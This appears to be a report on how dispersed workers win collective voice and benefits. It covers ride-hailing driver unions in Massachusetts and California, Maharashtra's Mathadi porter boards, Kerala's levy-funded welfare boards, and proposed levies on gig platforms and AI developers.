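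In 2015 Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain collectively, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that antitrust law could apply to the scheme, because Washington State had neither clearly authorised such price-setting nor supervised it.

The European Commission answered the problem in 2022 with guidelines on self-employed people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. Under the guidelines, they may bargain collectively over working conditions, including pay, if their situation is comparable to that of employees. The Commission counts three groups as comparable:

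- people who earn at least half of their work income from one client;
- people who work side by side with the client's employees;
- people who work through a digital labour platform.

The Commission also promises not to act against other solo workers who bargain with a much stronger company, such as one with ten or more staff or a yearly turnover above €2 million.

A courier in Lisbon or a data labeller in Warsaw who gets her tasks through a platform should therefore be fairly safe. An illustrator is in a weaker position if she wants to join others in setting a price for training a model on their existing pictures, since that looks more like licensing property than agreeing working conditions. The guidelines remove one obstacle to bargaining, but they do not bind the courts or require any company to negotiate. The couriers still have to organise themselves and persuade the platform to negotiate.

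### Driver bargaining laws in Massachusetts and California

Two American states have gone further and required companies to bargain. Both rely on a doctrine that exempts private price-setting from antitrust law if the state has clearly chosen it and actively supervises it. Seattle failed to meet these conditions. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) declares that the benefits of agreements between drivers and companies outweigh their anticompetitive effect, and requires a state board's approval for each one. MacDonald and Ring (2026), whose law firm represents employers, note that courts have not yet tested such laws.

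The California law also helps unions find the members of a dispersed group. Every quarter, ride-hailing companies must give the board the names and contact details of drivers with at least 20 rides in the past six months. The board counts a driver as active if she has completed at least the median number of rides. A union with the support of 10 per cent of active drivers receives a list of all active drivers, and at 30 per cent it can come to represent every driver in the state. Because active drivers are roughly the busier half, 30 per cent of them may be only about 15 per cent of the drivers the companies report. The legislature based the thresholds on active drivers on the grounds that regular drivers have more at stake than occasional ones, much as Brighouse and Fleurbaey would argue.

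The list seems to have helped. By late June 2026, the California Gig Workers Union had received it and organisers were using it to contact drivers (Wolverton, 2026, *SEIU-backed group takes big step in unionizing Uber, Lyft drivers*). The board confirmed on 7 August that the union had reached 30 per cent and certified it on 9 September. By the end of that month, organisers were planning to survey drivers on their priorities before bargaining began (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*).

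Massachusetts started earlier, after voters approved a ballot measure in November 2024. A union there needs support from 5 per cent of active drivers to file a petition and 25 per cent to be certified. The App Drivers Union began its drive in January 2025 and reached 32 per cent, according to GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026). In May 2026 it became the first certified union of ride-hailing drivers in the country, and it represents about 70,000 people.

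The union started talks with the companies in August, through a bargaining committee of 100 members. Solis (2026), in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*, reported on 17 November that the two sides had a tentative agreement on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about what should happen before a company deactivates a driver's account. They had not yet discussed pay. Mike Vartabedian, the union's principal officer, said that the app had shut out drivers who shared a name with someone else. Some drivers told the union that they had failed the photo check after shaving, or because they took the picture outside the car. Lyft said that drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns. The union is already bargaining over the errors of an automated system, which gives it a way to influence the system's evaluation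 and settings that few dispersed groups have.

The companies cannot just wait for the union to give up, because from 18 November 2026 either side can ask the state for a mediator. If they still disagree 30 days after the mediator's appointment, either can ask for arbitrators to decide the terms. But the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization* says the union could be removed at this stage. Before the state appoints the arbitrators, drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter vote on whether to go to arbitration or remove the union. Regular drivers also vote on any negotiated agreement, which takes effect only if the state approves it. The drivers could gain a binding say in the terms, though the state can still refuse them. In California, a ballot measure that the companies won in 2020 limits what arbitrators may impose.

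Free-riding becomes a problem again once there is a contract. Its terms will apply to every ride-hailing driver in Massachusetts, but no driver has to pay union dues. Olson would expect many drivers to accept the higher pay without contributing. The laws make it easier to form a union, but each union must still give drivers reasons to keep supporting it.

They also favour unions that already exist. In California an organisation must have advocated for drivers for at least five years and have experience negotiating collective agreements, or be affiliated with one that has. This helps keep out groups set up by a company, which the law bans anyway, but it also makes it hard for a new group of drivers to qualify. The Service Employees International Union, one of the largest in the country, backs the certified union, and when the certified union reached 30 per cent, the board said no other organisation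 was eligible to compete with it.

Ride-hailing companies accepted the California law as part of a political bargain that included a second bill, which cut the insurance they must carry for crashes in which the other motorist has too little coverage. Some people hurt in such crashes may therefore receive less compensation under the bargain that gave drivers their new rights.

Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, asks whether unions are legitimising the companies' business model by bargaining for drivers who remain independent contractors, with no right to the federal minimum wage. Rideshare Drivers United, another California group, estimates that drivers take home about $6.20 an hour after expenses and waiting time. Fong also recalls that unions dropped their demand that fast-food chains share liability for how franchisees treat workers, in return for a higher minimum wage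 and a state council for the industry. The wage rose to $20 an hour, but the council has no chair and has not met for more than a year.

The alternative is to make drivers employees first. British Columbia changed its law in 2023 to do this, and in April 2026 about 1,000 Uber drivers in the city of Victoria won a contract. Drivers in California cannot easily pursue both routes, because the bargaining law excludes anyone whom a court or the federal labour board finds to be an employee. Illinois passed a law like California's in August 2026. According to campaign figures that Fong cites, the state laws cover 800,000 drivers in California, 100,000 in Illinois and 70,000 in Massachusetts. As of late November 2026, none of these drivers had a contract.

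## Tripartite boards: the Mathadi workers of Maharashtra

The drivers' unions in Massachusetts and California face a handful of large companies, while a porter in an Indian wholesale market may carry sacks for a dozen merchants in a week and be employed by none of them. Since 1969, the state of Maharashtra has had a law under which a board of porters, merchants and state government representatives sets the porters' rates, collects the money from the merchants and pays the porters. Several Indian states have recently copied parts of this design in their laws on platform work.

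### Boards, councils and committees

A tripartite board is a statutory body on which workers, those who pay for their work and the state all hold seats. A works council needs an employer, because the employees of one company elect it to deal with that company's managers, and the state has no seat on it. An advisory committee may have the same members as a tripartite board, but it can only make recommendations. A regulator can make binding decisions, but its officials make them without the workers, even if they hold hearings first.

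A board's name doesn't always show whether workers bargain through it or are only consulted. South Africa's Wage Boards of the 1930s held public hearings and then drew up the rules themselves, as Horn explains in *Voice Regulation on the Informal Economy and New Forms of Work*. African unions used the hearings skilfully and sometimes changed the outcome, but they were still only being consulted. An essay on OnLabor, an American labour-law site, argues that the tripartite wage boards now appearing in the United States are a way of regulating with workers' help rather than a form of collective bargaining. Maharashtra's boards are closer to bargaining, because porters' unions and merchants negotiate the rates with each other.

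The idea was not new in 1969. Marshall, Shamir and colleagues, in *Key findings of the Transferability of Mathadi Board's project*, trace it to New Zealand and Australia, where boards regulated garment work that people did at home. Many countries had such boards in the first half of the twentieth century and later abolished them. India also had an example in its own ports. An Act of 1948 created boards that registered dock workers and regulated their employment, with advice from committees of dockers, employers and officials, according to Chikarmane and Narayanan (2023), in *I Will Not Auction My Back!*

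### From a contract to a law

"Mathadi" comes from a word for head, and "hamal" means porter. The porters were men, mostly farmers or farm labourers who had come to the city without their families. They carried loads of around 100 kilograms, according to Anjali S. (2026), in *The Mathadi Model and Gig Work Regulation*. They worked in gangs called *tollis*, and a gang leader or contractor found the jobs and collected the pay. India's post-independence labour laws covered employees, so they did not protect the porters.

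In 1955 porters in Pune formed a union, the Hamal Panchayat, led by Baba Adhav, a doctor who had seen the work damage their health. After years of unrest, the union signed a contract with the Poona Merchants' Chamber that laid down 15 rules and set rates for 46 separate tasks. This detail mattered because merchants often expected porters to do extra jobs, such as stacking, for nothing. The contract bound only those who signed it, so the union spent years lobbying the state for a law.

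Mumbai's porters were organising too. In 1962 a dockers' union told the government that 900 employers in the city used 20,000 porters, and demanded regular wages, medical benefits and pensions for them. The government appointed a committee, which reported in 1965 that few people on either side wanted an ordinary employment relationship. Most merchants were reluctant to hire the porters directly. The porters summed up their own position as "I will not auction my back", meaning that they preferred piece rates and the freedom to work for several merchants.

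The committee therefore proposed a special law to make the porters "employees in law", since they were not going to become employees in fact. It also recommended cooperatives, through which porters could supply their own labour. But the existing cooperatives had kept the gang leader's role, and men whom the big merchants favoured got more of the work. The government chose the special law rather than cooperatives.

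The porters had an advantage that many dispersed groups lack. Chikarmane and Narayanan point out that most of the porters came from a farming caste group, as did several leading politicians. The chief minister expected concessions to calm the cities and to win goodwill in the villages when the porters went home. Even so, the state introduced the boards gradually. Mumbai's grocery markets got a scheme in 1970 and Pune's in 1974, but some districts had none until the 2000s.

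### How a board handles a day's work

*The Maharashtra Mathadi, Hamal and Other Manual Workers Act* (1969), known as the Mathadi Act, defines "employer" broadly to cover porters who would otherwise have no employer. If a business engages porters through a contractor, the business is their employer. Otherwise, their employer is whoever has ultimate control over the place where they work.

Suppose a merchant in Pune is expecting a lorry of sugar. He and the porters must be registered with the board. He tells the board how many porters he needs, the board assigns them from its pool, and he records the work they do. He then sends the board their full wages at the board's rates, plus a levy for benefits and the board's costs. The board deducts the porters' savings contributions from their wages and pays them the rest. If the job falls through, the porters get "disappointment money", and if they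 have to wait more than two hours, they get a full day's wages.

A merchant who pays late may have to leave a deposit equal to an average month's wages. If he keeps paying late, the board can add a surcharge of up to 10 per cent. It can also stop sending him porters if he ignores a demand for the levy, which is a serious threat when he has a lorry of vegetables that will spoil in the heat.

The daily assignment of work is less centralised than the rules suggest. Gangs usually stay in their own markets, and officials move porters around only when demand shifts, for example when mangoes arrive in large quantities in summer.

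A board assigns work, records it and passes on the pay, much as a delivery platform does. The main difference is that the porters' unions help set the terms. Marshall and colleagues report that unions and employers renegotiate the rates every three years, and that the result binds everyone in the sector the board covers. They put earnings in Pune at between 7,000 and 45,000 rupees a month, which is high for informal work in India. But porters lose some of the freedom they wanted to keep, since a porter in the pool needs the board secretary's permission before taking a job with a registered merchant on his own account.

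The board also settles disputes about money. If a porter says that a merchant has underpaid him, the board can summon witnesses, demand documents and order payment. No court can question the order, and officials can collect the debt as they would unpaid land tax. Under the laws on accident compensation, payment of wages and maternity benefit, the board counts as the employer of the porters it pays. A porter with a dozen customers therefore deals with one body for most of his claims.

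### What the seats are worth

The Pune board has six seats for unions, six for traders' and industrial associations and two for the state. The Mathadi Act requires equal numbers of members for porters and employers. It limits the state to a third of their combined total, so the state could have had four seats in Pune.

If the board decides by majority, either the porters or the traders need the support of both officials to win, by eight votes to six. If the officials split, the vote is tied. The porters do not have a veto, but the traders cannot impose a rate on them without help from the state. Once the board has fixed a rate, a merchant cannot set it aside, so the porters' say is binding on the merchants.

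They have much less power in relation to the state. The government nominates every member, including those who represent the porters, and one of its officials chairs the board. It can remove any member it thinks no longer adequately represents the porters or employers, and it can give the board binding written directions. In Pitkin's terms, the state authorises the porters' representatives, so their accountability to the porters depends mostly on the unions they come from.

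### Two boards under the same law

Shelley Marshall, Hila Shamir, Anjali Sharma and Chinmayi Naik compared the boards of Pune and Aurangabad, another city in Maharashtra. Sharma and Naik did 38 interviews in 2022. For Pune, they spoke to three officials, three people who used porters' labour, five union representatives and ten porters. For Aurangabad, they spoke to three officials, four people who used porters' labour, three union representatives and seven porters. The team also studied the boards' documents and drew on interviews Marshall did in 2011 and 2013.

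The Pune and Aurangabad boards each had about 8,500 registered porters. In Pune, 7,000 were active, but in Aurangabad only 2,000 collected their wages through the board. Most of the Aurangabad porters in the study said that the board took bribes from companies in return for exempting them from registration. People in Pune, apart from the officials, sympathised with the difficulties that kept their board from doing more, while people in Aurangabad thought that board members used such difficulties as an excuse for incompetence and unwillingness.

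Both boards work under the same Act, so the law alone cannot explain the contrast. Marshall and colleagues attribute such differences to the government, the strength and activity of the unions, and how far merchants accept the board. Pune's porters had a union, a contract and agreed rates long before they had a board. The Hamal Panchayat has also set up a school for porters' children, negotiated housing on government land near the market and opened 12 canteens. Like SEWA's bank, these services give porters reasons to stay in the union between negotiations. Anjali S. adds that the people involved in Pune work close together, which makes it easier to meet and to notice who is not paying.

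The comparison has weaknesses. The two cities may differ in other ways, and the bribery allegation rests on what a majority of seven porters said. The Hamal Panchayat was also a partner in the study, so the team was not entirely independent of the organisation that the study presents most favourably. However, a 2018 state inquiry supports the basic contrast. It counted 6,490 porters and 2,769 employers on Pune's board, but only 1,762 porters and 375 employers on Aurangabad's.

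The inquiry also found that in all the boards, merchants mostly paid porters in cash and sent the board only the levy. This makes it hard for a board to check whether a merchant has paid the agreed rate or the right levy on it, which is a reason to be careful with the word "active".

Aurangabad also shows that filling a board's seats does not ensure that it works well. The board was full between 2013 and 2017, but a former representative told Chikarmane and Narayanan that all the members got their seats through political connections and that hardly any of them knew the work. A grocery merchant who had served on the board complained that nobody had ever visited a merchant to ask how the board was doing.

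### Boards with one member

In 1972 the legislature added a clause that lets the government appoint one person to act as a whole board. The clause applies if porters or employers refuse to nominate representatives, or if the government cannot form a board "for any reasons whatsoever". It was meant as a stopgap, but it has no time limit. Former board members told Chikarmane and Narayanan that almost all the boards had been one-person boards for more than 20 years. Pune was among the few exceptions. It had a full board for several periods, most recently from 2019 to June 2022. Between then and March 2023, the state had no tripartite boards.

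Subhash Lomte, general secretary of the state federation of Mathadi workers, says that in many districts the government leaves seats empty for 10 to 15 years after a board's term ends (Mukherji 2025, *Hamals resent change in 'their' law in Maharashtra*). Governments of different parties have done this, so it is hard to blame the vacancies on one party's hostility to unions. Ram Sharmale, a labour lawyer who worked with Adhav, thinks politicians and officials both benefit from the vacancies. He says the government telephones the boards to tell them which banks to put their money in, and that those banks then buy the state's bonds.

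A senior labour official defended the one-person boards, saying they consulted both sides closely and continuously without formal meetings. Such consultation may be useful, but it replaces six votes with advice that the official can ignore. Adhav wanted the full boards back, but argued that even a lazy one-man board provides a structure for savings, insurance and other benefits, and that unions can protest when it does not work. He is probably right about the benefits, because one official can run a payment office. It is harder to see how a one-person board can negotiate wages, because neither workers nor employers have a seat on it.

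The boards also lack staff. In 2018, 313 of their 583 approved posts were vacant. Marshall and colleagues found that the state was delaying appointments, although levies, not taxes, pay the salaries. Porters in Dhule, a northern district, said that the official in charge of their board had four districts to cover and did not like to travel. They wanted their children to get jobs at the boards. Some boards have employed former porters or their relatives as inspectors, and these inspectors know the work and the usual ways of cheating.

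### Who remains outside

Even the number of boards is uncertain. Chikarmane and Narayanan count 36. Marshall and colleagues give 34, of which only 14 are working, according to their interviewees. Anjali S. found 26 in official records. Part of the disagreement may come from boards whose markets have closed, such as Mumbai's cotton board, which had 21 porters in 2018. When Chikarmane and Narayanan used India's right-to-information law to ask the boards for data, only one supplied it. Others replied that the law did not apply to them, and most did not answer.

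The boards had about 116,000 workers according to the 2018 inquiry, and 143,500 according to a government website in 2021. People familiar with the system told Chikarmane and Narayanan that 30 to 80 per cent of porters work outside it. Mukherji cites an estimate of three million head-loaders in the state, which would mean the boards reach fewer than one in twenty. These estimates vary too much to give a reliable coverage rate, but most people Chikarmane and Narayanan asked thought more porters were outside the system than in it.

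Some workers are legally outside the scheme because the government can exempt an employer's workers if it judges that their existing benefits are at least as good. Marshall and colleagues could not establish how far these exemptions extend. Many other employers do not register. Lomte says these include the whole sugar industry and 90 per cent of firms in the state's industrial estates.

Merchants can save a lot of money by hiring unregistered porters. Suppose the agreed rate for unloading a lorry is 1,000 rupees and the levy adds 350. A merchant who hires unregistered porters for 900 saves 450 rupees per lorry. Until 2023 the maximum fine under the Act's general penalty was 500 rupees (about $6), less than the saving on two lorries. The maximum is now 500,000 rupees, but a prosecution can start only with a complaint from an inspector or another authorised person, and Pune's board had one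 inspector for about 8,000 porters.

Porters keep other porters out as well. A gang takes a new member only if two-thirds of its members agree, and the 2018 inquiry found that gangs preferred to share the work among themselves. Porters admitted that nobody made much effort to register migrants from other states. Because there is no proper pension, some men sell their places when they retire, for 100,000 to a million rupees ($1,250 to $12,500). Others hire a substitute and keep part of the pay. A board can thus turn some informal workers into insiders who protect their places, while those outside do the same work for less pay.

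Employers complain instead that people who claim to be Mathadi workers block deliveries until a company pays them off. Porters and board officials agreed that this happens, mostly in industrial areas and less in the markets.

The boards set the rates for carrying sacks but have little control over whether there is work. Forklifts, smaller vehicles and direct sales from farms have reduced the need for porters. In April 2026 the state ordered direct transport of foodgrains at government warehouses, which unions say could affect about 10,000 registered porters (Augustine, 2026, *MLC Neelam Gorhe Assures Mathadi Workers Of Govt Action On Job Security*). The porters have protested against the order because their seats on the boards give them no vote on whether their work is needed.

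### The fight over the Act

In July 2023 the state government introduced a bill to narrow the law. According to PRS Legislative Research's summary, *The Maharashtra Mathadi, Hamal and Other Manual Workers*, the bill would have removed iron and steel markets, salt pans and fishing from the Act and excluded workers on factory floors. New authorities made up entirely of state officials would have supervised the boards. The bill would also have abolished the advisory committee, on which porters and employers have seats, and the boards' orders on money would no longer have been final.

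According to Bhatnagar's *Lessons from the Mathadi Model*, the government withdrew the bill after the porters protested. The Mathadi Act as it stood in October 2025 fits this account, since it still included iron and steel, salt, fishing, the advisory committee and the final orders.

But an amendment that took effect in April 2025 revived some of the bill's ideas. It defines manual work as physical work done without the help of any machine, and excludes workers where the process is mechanical or automated. The labour minister said the changes would stop "bogus workers" from extorting money from employers. Lomte answered that nothing in the amendment dealt with extortion, and asked what the new definition meant for a porter who carries a load on his head and drops it onto a machine. The porters' federation complained that the government had not consulted it.

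The amendment also lets the government act without the advisory committee's advice if the committee "is not functional for any reason". The government appoints that committee, so it can avoid consulting it by leaving its seats empty, much as it has left seats empty on the boards.

At a rally of porters in September 2026, the chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, ruled out repealing the Act and said that a restructuring of all 36 boards had begun, according to IANS's *Mathadi Act to stay; 3,000 workers to get homes in Wadala* (2026). His promise suggests that the porters still have political influence, even where their seats on the boards are empty.

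### What an effective board needs

Marshall and colleagues conclude from their comparison that a board needs, above all, unions that organise the workers and associations that represent the businesses. Boards, they write, "do not overcome or compensate for the lack of mobilisation". Without a union, nobody can choose the workers' board members, tell them what to ask for or protest when the government leaves their seats empty. The merchants likewise need an association, because a deal with one of them would not commit the rest.

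Businesses must also see some value in the board. In Pune, a merchant who had represented employers for 20 years said that traders did not mind paying porters a little more, because it brought peace. The porters could offer peace only because they could disrupt the market. A group without that power may find businesses less willing to accept a board.

The remaining conditions concern enforcement. The board has to cover the whole sector, so that merchants who register do not lose business to those who stay out. It needs inspectors who stay long enough to learn the trade, and independent audits to catch corruption. These conditions are plausible, but two boards are too few to show which matter most or whether all are necessary.

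The priority given to organisation seems well founded, though a law can also help workers organise. Sharmale recalls that in the late 1960s the porters' unions were largely confined to Mumbai and Pune. Porters who were already organised won the Act, and it gave those in other districts something definite to organise for. They began to demand boards of their own, and the unions spread.

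## Welfare funds paid for by a levy

Besides setting porters' wages, the Mathadi boards collect a levy from merchants to pay for the porters' benefits. Governments have been more willing to copy the levy than the wage-setting. India has national funds for miners, film workers and people who roll bidis, and several states have passed laws to create similar funds for platform workers. Anjali S. points out that none of these state laws regulates pay.

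A levy, or cess, is a tax on a transaction or activity that is reserved for a named purpose. A welfare fund pools levy money and pays benefits to registered workers. A government can spend ordinary taxes as it likes, so a programme that depends on them can lose its money in the next budget. Maharashtra's board for domestic workers faces this risk because, according to Chikarmane and Narayanan, it has no revenue of its own and relies on what the state allocates.

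A levy also differs from an insurance premium, which the person who wants cover normally pays, and from a donation, which the donor can stop at any time. Some funds combine a levy with workers' contributions, such as the one in Kerala that construction workers pay 50 rupees a month into but that gets most of its money from a levy on building.

The central idea is that whoever benefits from the work should pay, whether or not they are the employer. A merchant gains from every sack the porters carry, even if he doesn't employ the porters. Nikhil Dey, an activist who worked on Rajasthan's law for gig workers, told WIEGO that the porters' board went beyond the employment relationship but still raised money on the basis of an economic one. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer whose model was trained on an illustrator's pictures.

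### What a levy adds to 100 rupees of pay

A merchant in Pune who owes a porter 100 rupees pays the board 135. Anjali S. gives the breakdown for Pune and for Aurangabad, where the levy on the same amount is 30 rupees.

| Purpose | Pune (rupees) | Aurangabad (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Provident fund (retirement savings) | 12 | 12 |
| Gratuity (a lump sum on leaving the work) | 5 | 2 |
| Bonus | 11.5 | 8.33 |
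| Leave and holidays | 3 | 0.67 |
| Compensation | 1 | 1 |
| Administration | 2.5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **35** | **30** |

Most of the levy is deferred pay. In Pune, 31.5 of the 35 rupees go back to the porter as savings, gratuity, bonus or leave. Administration takes a fourteenth of the levy in Pune but a fifth in Aurangabad, perhaps because far fewer porters there collect their wages through the board, so each covers a larger share of its fixed costs.

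The recent gig-work laws add a levy of 1 to 5 rupees to every 100. Anjali S. calls this largely symbolic, and even 5 rupees would cover less than half of what a Pune merchant pays into the provident fund alone. But Pune's board sets aside only 1 rupee for compensation, so a small levy may be enough to insure riders against accidents, though it cannot give them a comparable pension.

### Kerala's funds

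The southern state of Kerala has used welfare funds more widely than any other part of India. Ram (2022), in *Funds Spent*, traces them to 1969, when a communist-led government created a fund for toddy workers, who produce palm wine. Wage bargaining was driving employers out of the trade, and the fund offered workers another way to gain. In the 1980s, rival unions competed to organise porters, drivers and fishing workers, and demanded a fund for each trade. The state set up nine funds in the 1980s and seven in the 1990s.

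By March 2025 there were 31 boards, 16 of them under the Labour Department, according to The Week's *No cut in welfare pension govt considering hike says Kerala Finance Minister* (2025). The opposition leader, V. D. Satheesan, said more than ten million workers depended on them.

CAG's *Implementation of Welfare Schemes* (2024), a chapter of an audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, lists the benefits for members of the construction workers' fund. They include a monthly pension from the age of 60, 15,000 rupees for a birth and 10,000 rupees for the marriage of each of two children. A family gets 25,000 rupees when a member dies and 300,000 if the death was an accident at work. The pension reached 1,600 rupees a month (roughly $20) in 2021.

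How much a fund can offer depends on how much money its trade brings in. The News Minute's *Kerala* reports that the toddy workers' board had 27.1 billion rupees for 20,770 members, or about 1.3 million rupees each. The farm workers' board had 3.2 billion rupees for 2.5 million members, or about 1,270 rupees each, and owed them more than it held. Liquor brings in much more money that can be levied, but farm workers are unlikely to need a thousand times less help. Separate funds for each trade therefore do little for workers in poor trades.

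Collecting dues is another weakness of these funds. Kerala Kaumudi's *Welfare Fund Board* (2025) reports that 76,907 of 218,438 establishments registered with the shop workers' fund were behind on their dues. The fund has about 1.8 million members, and the government was still paying their pensions on time.

### The construction workers' cess

A national law of 1996 put a levy, called a cess, on building work. States may charge 1 to 2 per cent of construction costs. The usual rate is 1 per cent, so a building that costs 50 million rupees brings in 500,000. Workers aged 18 to 60 can register if they have worked on building sites for at least 90 days in the past year. Each state has a board on which the government, employers and workers should have equal numbers of seats.

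Most states have spent far less of this money than they have collected. Ram cites figures submitted to India's Supreme Court showing that states had collected about 375 billion rupees and spent only 95 billion on workers. Kerala was an exception, having spent nearly 99 per cent of what it had collected by May 2017. Ram attributes this to decades of pressure from unions, street protests and questions in the state assembly.

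Maharashtra is closer to the national pattern. In its 2025 audit of the state, CAG found that the board had used only 26 per cent of its available funds on benefits over the five years to March 2022. Over the same period, its balance rose from 58.6 billion rupees to 116.7 billion, or about 108,000 rupees for each of its 1.08 million active registered workers. Yet 60 per cent of claims took more than a year to approve, and the board was short of 89 per cent of its staff.

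The auditors also doubted many of the registrations. In two offices in Kolhapur district, workers had registered with 7,389 certificates of employment from 14 contractors. The contractors said they had issued only 251, so the other 7,138 may be false, and the fund was probably paying some people who did not do the work. When auditors and officials visited 48 sites, they found that 64 per cent of the workers were not registered, so the fund was probably also missing most of the people it was meant to help.

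The state also collected too little, though this was a lesser problem than the board's inability to spend the money it had. In 57 of the cases the auditors checked, officials left out part of the built-up area when they worked out the cost, and the state lost 294 million rupees. Officials also charged the cess on a building's estimated cost and did not adjust the charge when they knew the final cost.

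Kerala's welfare board for construction workers ran short of money for pensions. CAG's *Functioning of Kerala Building and Other Construction Workers' Welfare Board* shows that its cash fell from 9.1 billion rupees in March 2019 to 1.35 billion in March 2023. The state had raised the pension by almost half since 2018, while the number of pensioners grew from 262,000 to 324,000. A full year of pensions for that many people costs 6.2 billion rupees, but the levy brought in only 3.8 billion in 2022–23. The board paid only four months of pensions that year, and it borrowed from the welfare funds for motor transport workers and porters.

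Better collection would have helped for a while. According to CAG's *Welfare of Building and Other Construction Workers* (2024), builders had paid the cess on fewer than half of the buildings that officials had assessed, leaving a shortfall of 5.4 billion rupees, enough to pay pensions for about ten months. By 2025 the board owed its members 13.9 billion rupees, and Satheesan told the assembly that pensions were 14 months late. The finance minister replied that the boards were managed effectively. He also said that local governments had taken over collecting the cess and now did it online (Onmanorama, 2025).

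Ram's account supports the view that boards spend more of their funds where unions are strong, but the Maharashtra and Kerala boards also had very different amounts of money per member. Maharashtra collected about 14,000 rupees a year for each worker registered in 2022. Kerala collected about 1,800, partly because it had registered almost twice as many workers in a state with less than a third of the population. Maharashtra's fund has more money per member partly because so many of the state's building workers are unregistered.

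Kerala's register also has a gap, because the board did not let migrants from other Indian states join the main fund. It ran a separate fund for them, which spent 16.9 million rupees in five years, or about 100 rupees for each of its 165,000 members.

The state budget now pays part of the cost of the funds' pensions. Onmanorama's *Govt sanctions ₹128 cr for pension disbursal of welfare fund board beneficiaries* (2026) reports that Kerala provided 1.29 billion rupees for the boards' June pensions, or just under 2,000 rupees for each of some 650,000 pensioners. A fund that needs this help has lost much of the independence that a levy was meant to give it.

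### What a gig levy yields

Telangana, the state around Hyderabad, brought rules for its gig workers' welfare fund into force on 14 November 2026. Companies whose platforms connect customers with gig workers must pay a levy of up to 2 per cent of each payment to a worker. *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the state's labour department expects the levy to raise 1.03 billion rupees a year at 1 per cent and 2.06 billion (206 crore) at 2 per cent, for nearly 600,000 workers.

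At the maximum rate, the fund would therefore get about 3,430 rupees a year for each worker, or 286 a month. The estimate implies average platform pay of about 14,300 rupees a month. A levy at Pune's rate of 35 per cent would raise about 60,000 rupees a year for each worker on the same pay.

IANS reported from the launch that the state had promised each worker accident insurance of 500,000 rupees and health insurance of a million. The opposition politician Rahul Gandhi spoke there of a 1 per cent charge, which would provide about 1,720 rupees per worker. If one worker in a thousand claimed the full accident sum each year and one in fifty had a hospital bill of 50,000 rupees, claims would cost 1,500 rupees per worker, leaving little for administration and nothing for a pension. The promised insurance therefore looks affordable only if claims stay fairly low.

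The rules forbid aggregators to deduct the levy from workers' pay, but a company that sets its own rates can recover the money by lowering them slightly the following month. Pune's merchants can't do this so easily because the porters' unions negotiate the rates. Without some control over pay, it will be hard to tell whether companies or workers are paying the levy.

### Charging payouts or turnover

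India's national Code on Social Security, passed in 2020, also requires aggregators to contribute 1 to 2 per cent of their annual turnover to a fund, capped at 5 per cent of what they pay workers. The labour ministry now wants to base the contribution on individual transactions or payouts. In Business Standard's *Turnover-linked levy could be fairer for gig workers than payouts* (2026), analysts and industry sources who spoke to the Press Trust of India object that this would fall most heavily on businesses with many small transactions, such as ride-hailing.

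For example, suppose a passenger pays 100 rupees for a ride, of which the driver gets 80 and the company keeps 20. Another customer pays 500 rupees for a meal, of which the delivery rider gets 40 and the delivery company keeps 100. A 2 per cent levy on payouts to workers costs the ride company 1.60 rupees and the delivery company 0.80. A 2 per cent levy on the companies' own revenue costs the ride company 0.40 rupees and the delivery company 2. The ride company would pay four times as much under the levy on payouts, and the delivery company less than half as much.

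The industry is right that the burden would be uneven. It is less clear that this is unfair, since the ride company also depends more on the work the fund is meant to protect. A levy on payouts is also more practical than one on turnover, because platforms already record every payment, while a company with several businesses can dispute how much of its turnover comes from gig work. Dey likes the link between each worker's time and the money collected, because it helps every worker get a fair share.

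But an app company can also avoid a levy on payouts by charging drivers a fixed daily fee and having passengers pay them directly, since it then makes no payouts. A law that bases its levy on payouts needs a second rule for such apps, perhaps one that applies the levy to fares.

### Whether a fund brings influence

A levy could pay for things that dispersed groups rarely manage to fund, such as organisers or an engineer who can examine a pay formula. One per cent of the most that Telangana's levy could raise would employ about 50 people at 400,000 rupees a year. Indian construction workers' welfare boards would need clear legal authority to spend money this way. India's Comptroller and Auditor General objected when Kerala's board refunded workers' own contributions at retirement, because neither the law nor the government had approved the refunds.

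Funds can still help unions indirectly. Kerala's construction workers often register with a certificate from a trade union, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with one. This is the kind of private benefit that Olson thought large groups needed. The certificates also give unions power over who gets a pension. CAG wants the board to check that they are genuine.

A fund's register may be even more useful. Rajasthan's law automatically registers everyone who works on a platform, and its board is supposed to monitor payments made through a digital system. Unions with access to these records could find drivers and see what companies pay them without first collecting thousands of signatures.

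However, a fund can give people benefits instead of a say in decisions. Dey recalls that "no platform can argue against the need for welfare rights", and calls this the breakthrough in Rajasthan. Focusing on welfare was a good tactic, but companies may find welfare easier to accept because they can pay the fee and keep control of fares, ratings and suspensions. Dey describes the law as only a first step.

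Workers with seats on the board that runs the fund could help decide how its money is used, as well as receive benefits. WIEGO's *Governance and social protection for workers in informal employment* observes that social security boards often leave out informal workers, and praises India's welfare boards for giving them a voice. But Maharashtra appointed no workers or employers to its construction board after June 2021. The empty seats cannot explain all of the board's surplus, which was already large well before then, but they left workers with no vote on how to use it.

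In his 2002 study of Kerala, *The welfare fund model of social security for informal sector workers*, K. P. Kannan found that workers needed sustained collective action to win the funds, and that bureaucracy then caused many problems in running them.

### Levies on AI companies and voluntary grants

Some recent proposals would make AI companies pay people they do not employ. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with Axios. Companies would pay perhaps 3 per cent of their revenue from AI models to the government, which would redistribute it. A company earning $10 billion a year from its models would pay $300 million. The government would control the money, and this would be an ordinary tax unless a law reserved the revenue for a named purpose. Workers in other countries, such as data labellers in Nairobi, would have no claim on what the United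 States collected.

A proposal that India's industry department published in December 2025 is closer to a welfare fund. Developers could train models on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, in exchange for a share of their revenue. A committee chosen by the government would set the rate. A body made up of rights-holders' organisations would collect the money and distribute it to creators, including those who belong to none of these organisations but have registered their works.

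Creators' organisations would therefore control how the levy is distributed but not its rate, and individual creators would lose the right to refuse the use of their work. This suits an illustrator who wants to be paid for pictures that developers would probably use anyway, but it doesn't help one who wants to keep her pictures out of a model.

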